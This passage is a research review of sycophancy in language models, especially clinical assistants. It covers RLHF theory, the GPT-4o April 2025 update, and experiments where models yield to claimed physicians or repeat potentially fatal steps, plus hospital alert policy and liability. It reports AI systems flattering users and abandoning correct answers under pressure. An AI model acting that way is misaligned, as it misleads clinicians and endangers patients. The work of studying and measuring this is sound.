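The example assumes that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, that nothing else about the answers affects their scores, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the best possible result. A penalty weight only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards, so 0.1 isn't a typical value for real assistants. The example shows how amplification works, but it can't be used to predict its size.

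### When training increases agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea that raters' preferences cause sycophancy. All five assistants in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, tended to shift toward the user's view. For example, when a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

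To look for a cause of assistants' tendency to agree with users, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

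In the worked example, a preference of 56% would still raise agreement from 20% to 74%. But the raters also preferred truthful answers, and when the user is wrong, the truthful answer is the one that corrects them. An equally strong preference for truth would cancel the effect. This may be why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers to score well with the reward model used to train Claude 2.

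In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically when each result should occur. Light training increases agreement with a user's false belief if, among the answers the starting model might give, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that correct the user. As training becomes stronger, the highest-reward answers matter more than the average.

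Training can reduce agreement even when agreeing answers win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose they win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the remaining tenth, which are exceptionally clear. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the clearest corrections have such high rewards that the average reward for agreeing answers is about 0.09 lower than for corrections. Training would therefore reduce agreement. If a few agreeing answers are unusually appealing, training can instead increase agreement even though agreeing answers lose most comparisons.

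The theory also implies that training changes little if the starting model puts such high probability on the facts that it almost never agrees with the false belief. But the starting rate of agreement has to be very low. With the reward gap and penalty weight from the worked example, training would raise a rate of 1% to 37%, and a rate of 0.1% to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

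These reward models favoured correction for most questions, but agreement for a large minority. Simple repairs may not remove the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in five reward models, including the highest-ranked one on a public leaderboard. They reduced other faults, such as a length bias, by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation of an answer, but sycophancy was resistant to this method.

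Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis could rate answers this way. A physician hired to rate answers about someone else's case has no earlier diagnosis to defend, although he may make the same mistake.

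### How much raters favour agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for agreeable answers isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The model matched human labels in about 92% of the cases checked. The table compares the answers people preferred with those they rejected.

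| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps were small and often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims, the results differed between datasets. When the invalid claim was about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

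Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. That seems right, but small differences in how often raters prefer agreement don't rule out a large effect after training. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the worked example. Many of these comparisons involved users who were right. But the researchers point out that a reward model trained on many valid claims could learn to favor agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

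None of these datasets was designed to record clinicians' preferences, and they show no consistent pattern in how raters behave when more is at stake. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

User profiles may also cause sycophancy. In the same study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. A medical assistant that keeps a profile of each doctor might become more agreeable even if it is never trained on her ratings.

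### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that Reddit users shared examples of it congratulating people for stopping their medication.

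OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

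OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results. A company that relies on users' approval both to train an assistant and to decide whether to release it may miss sycophancy at both stages.

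The episode is evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it doesn't isolate the effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its account of the causes as an early assessment, and doesn't report how much sycophancy remained when only the thumbs-up reward was removed. The feedback came from ChatGPT's general users, who may want different things from an assistant than doctors do.

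### Whether medical assistants hold their ground

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 questions about medical research. After each model answered, a simulated user challenged it four times. The user first expressed mild confusion, then repeated the objection, offered a personal counterexample, and finally questioned the model's credibility. The table gives results for five of the models.

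| Model | Diagnosis kept after first challenge | Diagnosis kept after fourth | Research answer kept after fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 92% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% | 16% |

On the research questions, which allowed only "yes", "no" or "maybe", most models gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. GPT-5 gave up 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as misplaced confidence. Another possible reason is that models tended to settle on "maybe", which gives the user less to dispute. A model that stuck to "maybe" when the right answer was "yes" or "no" would have kept a wrong answer.

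The study counted any change of answer as sycophancy, even from wrong to right, and did not present the user as a clinician. The ranking of the models may also not hold in other situations. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for care they didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in during 46.7% of encounters and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none, the reverse of their order in the table.

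Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether a claim of expertise makes models more compliant. They took multiple-choice questions from medical exams and added a user's statement, "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong option. In a second version, the user first claimed to be a medical expert.

| Model | Change in accuracy, ordinary user | Change in accuracy, claimed expert |
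|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | −0.3 points | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4o | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | −2.4 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.9 | −11.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −7.5 | −19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −4.2 | −19.8 |

Some deference to experts is reasonable because they are usually right, and the test included no correct suggestions, so deferring could not improve a model's score. But the models resisted wrong suggestions much better when the researchers put the expert's role in the assistant's background instructions instead of the user's message. A model that deferred because experts are reliable should have deferred equally in both cases.

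A much larger experiment also found more deference to claimed physicians. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. If a model answered a medical question correctly, the user challenged it with a false claim, which a physician had checked for plausibility. Models adopted the claim in 9.0% of these trials when the user claimed to be a physician and 5.1% when the user was a lay person. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of adopting the claim were 2.62 times as high for claimed physicians.

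Models also yielded more to medical students than to nurses, so respect for expertise doesn't fully explain this result. When users challenged an answer with a false claim, models gave in less often if the claim came with invented sources (5.7% with several sources) than if it came with none (8.7%). Ping and colleagues found that the models examined such sources more closely after giving an answer.

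The rates in this study are far lower than those Kim and colleagues report, but the two aren't comparable. Ping's users challenged the model once, and its response counted as sycophantic only if it adopted a specific false claim. Kim's users persisted for four turns, and even a change from "yes" to "maybe" counted as sycophantic.

### When the assistant repeats the clinician's ideas

A clinician may also influence an assistant just by sharing her reasoning, as seems to have happened in Everett's trial. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which varied how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's list of diagnoses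 and next steps. They still instructed the model to do its own analysis.

After seeing an expert clinician's list of diagnoses, the models included at least three of them in 93.5% of runs, compared with 65.8% when they worked alone. They also included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often than when working alone. This drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop at its highest reasoning setting.

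Much of the average gain from sharing one's reasoning may be of no use to the clinician. It occurs when the expert's list already contains the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying from the list. Scores fall when she has missed the diagnosis, which is when she most needs a second opinion.

The misleading lists also included next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

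Lopez and colleagues call this behaviour content steering and distinguish it from sycophancy. A model might repeat a diagnosis from the clinician's list to please her, or because it treats the list as evidence about the patient, as a human colleague would. But as with Everett's assistant, the repeated ideas aren't independent confirmation.

### The missing link between clinicians' ratings and sycophancy

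The evidence supports each part of the path from ratings to sycophancy to a different degree.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clinicians trust advice more when it matches their own view | Experiments with mock systems, some including students |
| Raters sometimes prefer agreement with a false claim | Preference data from general users and crowdworkers, with mixed results |
| Training on such preferences can increase sycophancy | Mathematical theory, tests on general questions, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o |
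| Models tested on medical questions often yield to users, including claimed physicians | Several experiments with simulated users |
| Training on clinicians' ratings makes assistants yield to clinicians | Inferred from the other four |

None of these studies compares a clinical assistant before and after training on clinicians' ratings. The medical tests used general-purpose models. A model that gives in to a user who claims to be a physician may have learned this from general users' feedback or from text in which people defer to doctors. Clinicians' ratings could even reduce sycophancy, since doctors can recognise some errors that crowdworkers would miss.

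A direct test would train several copies of one model. One copy would learn from clinicians who rated answers to their own questions after committing to a diagnosis, and another from doctors who rated the same answers without knowing that diagnosis. Researchers would then measure how often each copy gave way to doctors who were wrong and to doctors who were right. If the first copy gave way more often to doctors who were wrong, the result would support both the claim that ratings can train sycophancy and Shapira's conjecture about who does the rating.

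### Scoring disagreements against a reference diagnosis

One remedy is to stop using ratings to judge who was right. For cases with a reference diagnosis, such as one confirmed by a biopsy, the company can reward the assistant for matching that diagnosis, even if the doctor disagrees. The table compares this approach with ratings from the ideally rational clinician described earlier.

| Clinician's diagnosis | Assistant's answer | Her rating | Score against the reference |
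|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 96 | 100 |
| Right | Gives a wrong diagnosis | 59 | 0 |
| Wrong | Agrees | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong | Gives the right diagnosis | 59 | 100 |

The two methods rank the answers in opposite order when the clinician is wrong. The company could still use her ratings for qualities such as clarity and relevance.

Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction, which keeps the ordinary reward but subtracts a penalty when the assistant agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the reward gap and keep agreement at 20%. This prevents training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove the sycophancy the assistant started with. It also requires identifying false beliefs, so in medicine it too would depend on a reference diagnosis.

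The training cases must include doctors who are right as well as doctors who are wrong. Otherwise an assistant could score well by contradicting everyone. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves its top mark for a response that neither gives in nor becomes "unhelpfully rigid", and that respectfully explains the clinical basis for its disagreement. A score based only on the final diagnosis wouldn't measure how the assistant handles disagreement. It also wouldn't penalize an assistant that names the right diagnosis but leaves out the evidence against the doctor's plan.

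Reliable reference diagnoses are also hard to obtain. Many patients recover without a confirmed diagnosis, and those who have a biopsy or a long hospital stay aren't typical of the rest. An expert panel can supply some of the missing diagnoses, but an assistant trained on them will learn the panel's mistakes. When a treatment question has several acceptable answers, no single reference answer would be fair.

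Some measures need no new training. Lopez and colleagues report that telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this method, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it takes more compute than a single run.

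Even an assistant trained on perfect references could learn to be too stubborn. In a written case, a doctor who contradicts the reference is wrong, but in a clinic she may know something that isn't in the record. An assistant trained only on written cases would get no practice telling such objections from mistaken ones. To learn the difference, it would need cases where the doctor's objection adds a new finding that sometimes changes the right answer.

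## Purchasing, liability and regulation as pressures on what assistants say

Clinicians' reactions can also change a product without any model training. A hospital can switch off an alert that doctors override, and a buyer can choose the assistant that doctors like best. A maker can also change what its software displays because it fears lawsuits or regulators. Of these effects, only the removal of alerts is well documented. Most claims about how these pressures affect language-model assistants are inference.

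### How overrides lead hospitals to remove alerts

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends that hospitals keep reviewing alerts that clinicians often override and consider removing, editing or demoting them. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee turned this kind of review into a competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes two three-month rounds in 2020, in which 24 staff took part, including physicians, nurses and pharmacists.

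Before the programme, the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted 1.5% of them. Participants reviewed 84 of the alerts, switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 as they were. The number of alerts shown each week fell by 71,227, or about 15%. More than half of the drop (40,813) came from a single alert about chronic care management, which a primary care physician had flagged as unnecessary.

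*VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (VUMC News, 2022), the hospital's own account, describes all 71,227 alerts as interruptive, which can't be right because only 42,982 of the weekly alerts were interruptive to begin with.

Which alerts came up for review depended partly on how often clinicians had overridden them. The organisers gave each group of related alerts a burden score, which was the number of times it had appeared plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that clinicians had overridden. The flu vaccine alerts, for example, had appeared 39,740 times with 6,681 interruptive overrides, for a score of 106,550. The formula did not account for whether the overrides were appropriate.

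Participants earned points towards prizes, and burdensome or complex alerts were worth more. Under the published rules, analysing an alert with a burden rank of 10 and a complexity rank of 8 earned 72 points. A participant who also redesigned the alert, built the new version and evaluated the result earned 270 in total. The scheme therefore awarded more points for changing an alert than for concluding that it should stay. It also offered a separate prize for removing the most clicks.

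To prevent careless removal, participants were instructed to read a sample of the cases in which the alert had appeared and check the clinical evidence, and committees or the programme's sponsors had to approve changes. Some participants kept the warning but made it less intrusive. For instance, a mark beside the reading replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children. But McCoy and colleagues report no patient outcomes, so nobody knows whether any of the ten retired alerts had been preventing harm.

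Other hospitals have cut alerts by more. Northern Light Health's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping mCDS Alerting* (2023) reports 72% fewer irrelevant drug interaction alerts and 45% fewer spurious duplicate-drug alerts. The same project added alerts for drugs the system had not previously monitored, so a review prompted by complaints about alerts can also add warnings.

Clinicians' opinions can directly influence how a hospital revises its alerts. Daniels, Burlison and colleagues revised the drug interaction alerts at a children's hospital using surveys of how much clinicians valued each alert, along with alert data and an advisory group (*Optimizing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Using a Multidimensional Approach*, 2019). Interruptive interaction alerts fell by 40%, according to Williams, Malden and colleagues (*Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, 2021).

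A hospital described in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* asked its physicians which alerts were the most problematic. Its safety and information departments then removed two types of alert whose loss they considered a minimal risk. One of them, which only announced a "powerful drug", had ranked third among the physicians' complaints. The alert that physicians disliked most, about a deadline for pharmacists' checks, was not one of the two, so the departments did not choose by unpopularity alone.

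Software may soon make clinicians' complaints easier to act on. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise the comments clinicians leave when they override an alert, to guide the alert's redesign. These comments come only from clinicians who objected. One clinical leader told Khan and Schnipper that most of the comments at their Boston hospital were "very angry, like any comment section".

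### When removal takes away noise, and when it takes away warnings

The best evidence that fewer alerts can improve care comes from a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by an association of nurse leaders, reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations when the software showed alerts only for those combinations. The researchers chose which alerts to keep by how dangerous each combination was and judged the result by what patients were given, without using clinicians' override rates for either step.

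An override rate by itself can't identify noise. Suppose clinicians override two alerts equally often.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 950 | 950 |
| Relevant warnings | 10 | 600 |
| Relevant warnings heeded | 5 | 50 |
| Relevant warnings overridden | 5 | 550 |

Removing alert A spares clinicians 990 irrelevant interruptions and loses five useful corrections. Removing alert B eliminates 50 useful corrections, along with the chance to correct the other 550 cases through a clearer message or a different recipient. Both removals lower the hospital's override rate by the same amount. After alert B is removed, the log no longer records the cases in which it would have been right.

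In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers were mostly wrong to override kidney alerts and mostly right to override allergy alerts. A rule that retired every type of alert with an override rate above 75% would have removed both.

Clinicians override some alerts because the alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at one institution produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of three of the 11 had risen sharply within six months, which suggests a software fault or a change in how staff work. Deleting such an alert stops the overrides but doesn't restore the useful warning that a repair would.

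Narrowing an alert can also work better than deleting it. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, examined the most frequently overridden alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. They proposed 14 refinements and four removals, which would eliminate about 32% of the alerts they studied. About a tenth of the interaction alerts concerned clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, taken with drugs that reduce stomach acid. The evidence of harm is mixed and points mainly to two of these acid-reducing drugs, so they suggested a lower warning level for the others. They concluded that whether an override is appropriate matters more to patients than how often alerts are overridden.

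*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, similarly warns managers against relying on a single override rate. Premier, which sells software for analysing alerts, has a simpler sales message that competes with this advice. Its *Reducing Alert Fatigue in Healthcare* says that hospitals can look up whether clinicians ignored an alert "100 percent of the time" and remove alerts that aren't meaningful. It reports that one client cut its alerts by 75% in a year, but this is the vendor's own claim, and the figure doesn't show how many of the removed alerts were useful.

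Hospitals don't always remove alerts that clinicians override, however. At the Boston hospital, a team meets every month to review alerts that clinicians accept 1% of the time or less. Khan and Schnipper found that it retires zero to two a month, out of thousands, so most stay whether or not they are useful. The committees that asked for the alerts are reluctant to lose them, and one committee member described a general view that "over alerting is better than under alerting".

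### What makers report to buyers

A hospital decides which alerts to keep after it buys the software. Before that, it chooses between products, and each maker chooses which figures to advertise.

OpenEvidence, whose medical search assistant is free to American clinicians and funded by advertising, mostly reports how much its product is used. In its July 2025 funding announcement, it said that more than 40% of American physicians used the product and that clinicians consulted it over eight million times a month. In August 2025 it announced a score of 100% on the American medical licensing exam. These figures don't measure how the assistant responds to a physician who has a mistaken diagnosis. The usage figures count a consultation the same way whether the answer corrected the physician's error or repeated it, and the exam questions don't include a physician's opinion.

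In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a more detailed test that scores a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. The criteria reward accuracy. The results are divided into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, but none is specific to conversations in which a physician is wrong.

The first Penda Health study, which OpenAI helped to analyse, has the most relevant figures from a study involving a tool's maker. It shows that a maker can measure whether its tool corrects clinicians, though this takes far more work than counting log-ins.

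If makers compete on use and satisfaction, they might benefit from assistants that agree with clinicians. Lazarus (2026), in *How artificial intelligence sycophancy distorts clinical decision-making*, a physician's opinion piece, argues that satisfaction and continued use both reward agreement. He cites experiments with more than 2,400 people, in which participants trusted sycophantic chatbots more and rated their answers as better. But these experiments concerned personal conflicts, such as whether to apologise to someone. A doctor asking about a drug dose may be less attached to her opinion, and her patient could be harmed if it is wrong. It is not known whether clinicians stop using assistants that contradict them, and the claim that makers have made their assistants disagree less to keep such clinicians is conjecture.

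### How jurors judge a doctor who overruled AI

Liability affects doctors and the makers of clinical AI differently. A doctor who overrules a warning leaves evidence that a plaintiff could use against her. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied whether an AI system had missed it too.

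| Missed condition | AI also missed it: sided with the patient | AI had flagged it: sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's opinion alone changed how people judged it. When the researchers also told participants how often the AI's positive results were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The share fell less in the lung cancer case, and that change could have been due to chance.

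An older experiment suggests that following AI advice can protect a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient was harmed after treatment. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

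The brain bleed figures give a rough estimate of how far liability might distort a doctor's decision. Suppose she and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, and every error leads to a lawsuit. If she keeps her own answer and is wrong, a juror has a 72.9% chance of blaming her. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, the chance is 50%. Following the AI therefore lowers her risk of blame whenever she is less than about 59% sure of her own answer. A doctor who cared only about being right would follow it when she was less than 50% sure. On these assumptions, fear of blame changes her decision only when she is between 50% and 59% sure.

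In practice, the distortion probably depends on whether the AI raises an alarm or offers reassurance. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may order an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, while one who dismisses a true alarm may miss a cancer. Fear of liability could therefore make her accept the AI's alarms even when she is fairly sure they are false, but do little to make her accept its reassurances. Cases in which a radiologist correctly overruled an alarm also don't normally reach court, so she gets no credit there for being right.

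### How patients rate a doctor who overruled AI

Patients' opinions may push in the same direction. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), asked 1,606 American adults to imagine being screened for lung cancer. Participants read a radiologist's opinion, and three of the four groups also read an AI's. When the two disagreed, one measured the spot on the lung at 7 mm and recommended another scan in six months, while the other measured it at 9 mm and recommended further imaging immediately.

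| What participants read | Agreement with radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the test the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than AI | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than AI | 4.01 | 6.82 | 47.9% |

The radiologist in the last row gave the same advice as those in the first two rows, and lost support only because the AI had recommended more. Radiologists who agreed with the AI received no more support than those who worked alone. The penalty was therefore for recommending less than the AI, not for disagreeing with it in general.

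The average for radiologists who advised more testing combines opposite reactions. Compared with participants in the middle, those who generally want everything possible done (about 40% of participants) agreed with these radiologists more, and those who prefer to avoid unnecessary treatment (19%) agreed with them less. A radiologist whose patients have a different mix of preferences might well be worse off for being cautious.

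Most participants were not due for lung cancer screening, and they saw both recommendations side by side without being told how accurate either was. A hospital that showed patients only the radiologist's final opinion would probably avoid much of the effect.

### Whether clinicians avoid disagreement

Madanay and colleagues suggest that clinicians may feel compelled to agree with AI, or to recommend more than it does, to avoid bad reactions from patients and possible legal trouble. Neither their experiment nor the two on liability tested this prediction, because no clinicians took part in any of them.

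In the English chest-pain clinics, Johnson and colleagues found that some clinicians chose their inputs to get the recommendation they wanted. Penda's clinicians may have learned what to write to avoid a red warning. Either habit would prevent a record of the clinician overruling a warning. But clinicians might also do this to save time or get past a bad rule, and neither study shows that they were thinking about lawsuits.

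All of this evidence is about pressure on clinicians to agree with software, and it doesn't establish that software is under pressure to agree with clinicians. A doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling a warning might prefer an assistant that raises fewer objections, states them vaguely or doesn't store them, which would reward agreeable products. She might equally keep the assistant she has and obey it, which wouldn't reward any particular kind of product. The experiments can't show which response is more common.

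Makers, however, have a reason to include too many alerts. According to Khan and Schnipper, companies that supply alert rules want a complete inventory so that nobody can fault them for an omission. The Boston hospital had acquired most of its alerts from such suppliers as a bundle, unranked by severity. This account comes from the hospital's side, but it fits the large number of irrelevant drug alerts that clinicians report.

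A language-model assistant could protect its maker in a similar way by adding a long list of other possible diagnoses to every answer. In most lawsuits, the right diagnosis would then have been on the list, but a doctor might not notice that the assistant disagreed with her. No published evidence shows that makers do this for legal reasons.

### What American regulators require

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, such as AI that reads X-rays. To qualify, software must also work from medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

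The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The previous version, from 2022, generally excluded software from the exemption if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revised version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

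The older rule may have discouraged assistants from openly contradicting doctors. An assistant that named a single, different diagnosis risked being regulated as a medical device, while one that listed five options would often include the doctor's own and so avoid both regulation and open disagreement. If so, the revision weakens that incentive. This is an inference from the wording of the rules, not from makers' reports.

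The requirement for independent review does little to prevent sycophancy. The doctor must be able to check the reasons for a recommendation, but the software can still be given her opinion before it makes one. An assistant could repeat her mistaken diagnosis, cite real passages that support it, and let her review them all. Such support can be persuasive, as it seemed to be for the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study.

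Software that only summarises a patient's record may raise fewer regulatory questions, because it makes no explicit recommendation. Goodman, Yi and Morgan, in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (2024), warn that such a summary may still lean towards whatever the clinician seems to suspect. If she asks for a summary of a patient with possible pneumonia, it might emphasise a cough and leave out the swollen leg that suggests a blood clot, even though every sentence in it could be true. The warning is plausible, because Lopez and colleagues found that models' diagnoses shifted towards a clinician's list, but their experiment didn't test summaries.

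Other rules lead software to show more alerts. McCoy and colleagues note that federal regulations required American institutions to switch on checks for drug interactions and allergies. In Boston, committee members said their colleagues also feared a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, if a clinician missed something that an alert could have caught.

### Why buyers might pay for disagreement

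A tool that always agrees with the clinician can't catch her mistakes, so a hospital has little reason to buy it as a safety measure. In the earlier worked example with independent errors, the AI contradicts the clinician in 17 of her 20 errors and wrongly objects to 12 of her 80 correct diagnoses. Even if she follows only half of the correct objections, the AI can prevent eight or nine errors, minus any that its wrong objections cause.

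Hospitals spend money on software that contradicts their clinicians. Khan and Schnipper cite a study in which each new drug alert cost roughly $250 to $520 to create, plus 10% to 20% of that each year to maintain. Penda went further and coached its clinicians to act on warnings they had been ignoring. Safety committees that prefer too many alerts to too few also seem to want software that will challenge clinicians.

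This argument is strongest when an organisation chooses the tool and bears the cost of errors, and weaker when individual doctors choose, as they can with a free assistant on their own phones. These doctors also benefit when the assistant catches an error, but they have to put up with the 12 mistaken objections and may never learn which of the 17 correct ones they should have accepted.

Hospitals can count complaints and log-ins every week, but they have no obvious record of the errors a tool prevented. The randomized trial at Penda followed more than 9,000 patients and could not show that the tool reduced treatment failures. Even a hospital that wants to catch errors could therefore renew the contract of whichever assistant its doctors like best. This is the most plausible way for commercial pressure to make assistants agreeable, but no study has compared the products that hospitals keep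 with the ones they drop.

Buyers could reduce the problem by asking each maker for two figures from cases with a known diagnosis: how often the assistant objects when the doctor is wrong, and how often it objects when the doctor is right. For the AI in the example, these would be 17 of 20 and 12 of 80. With both figures, buyers could spot an assistant that always agrees, which would score zero on both, or one that always objects, which would score 100% on both.
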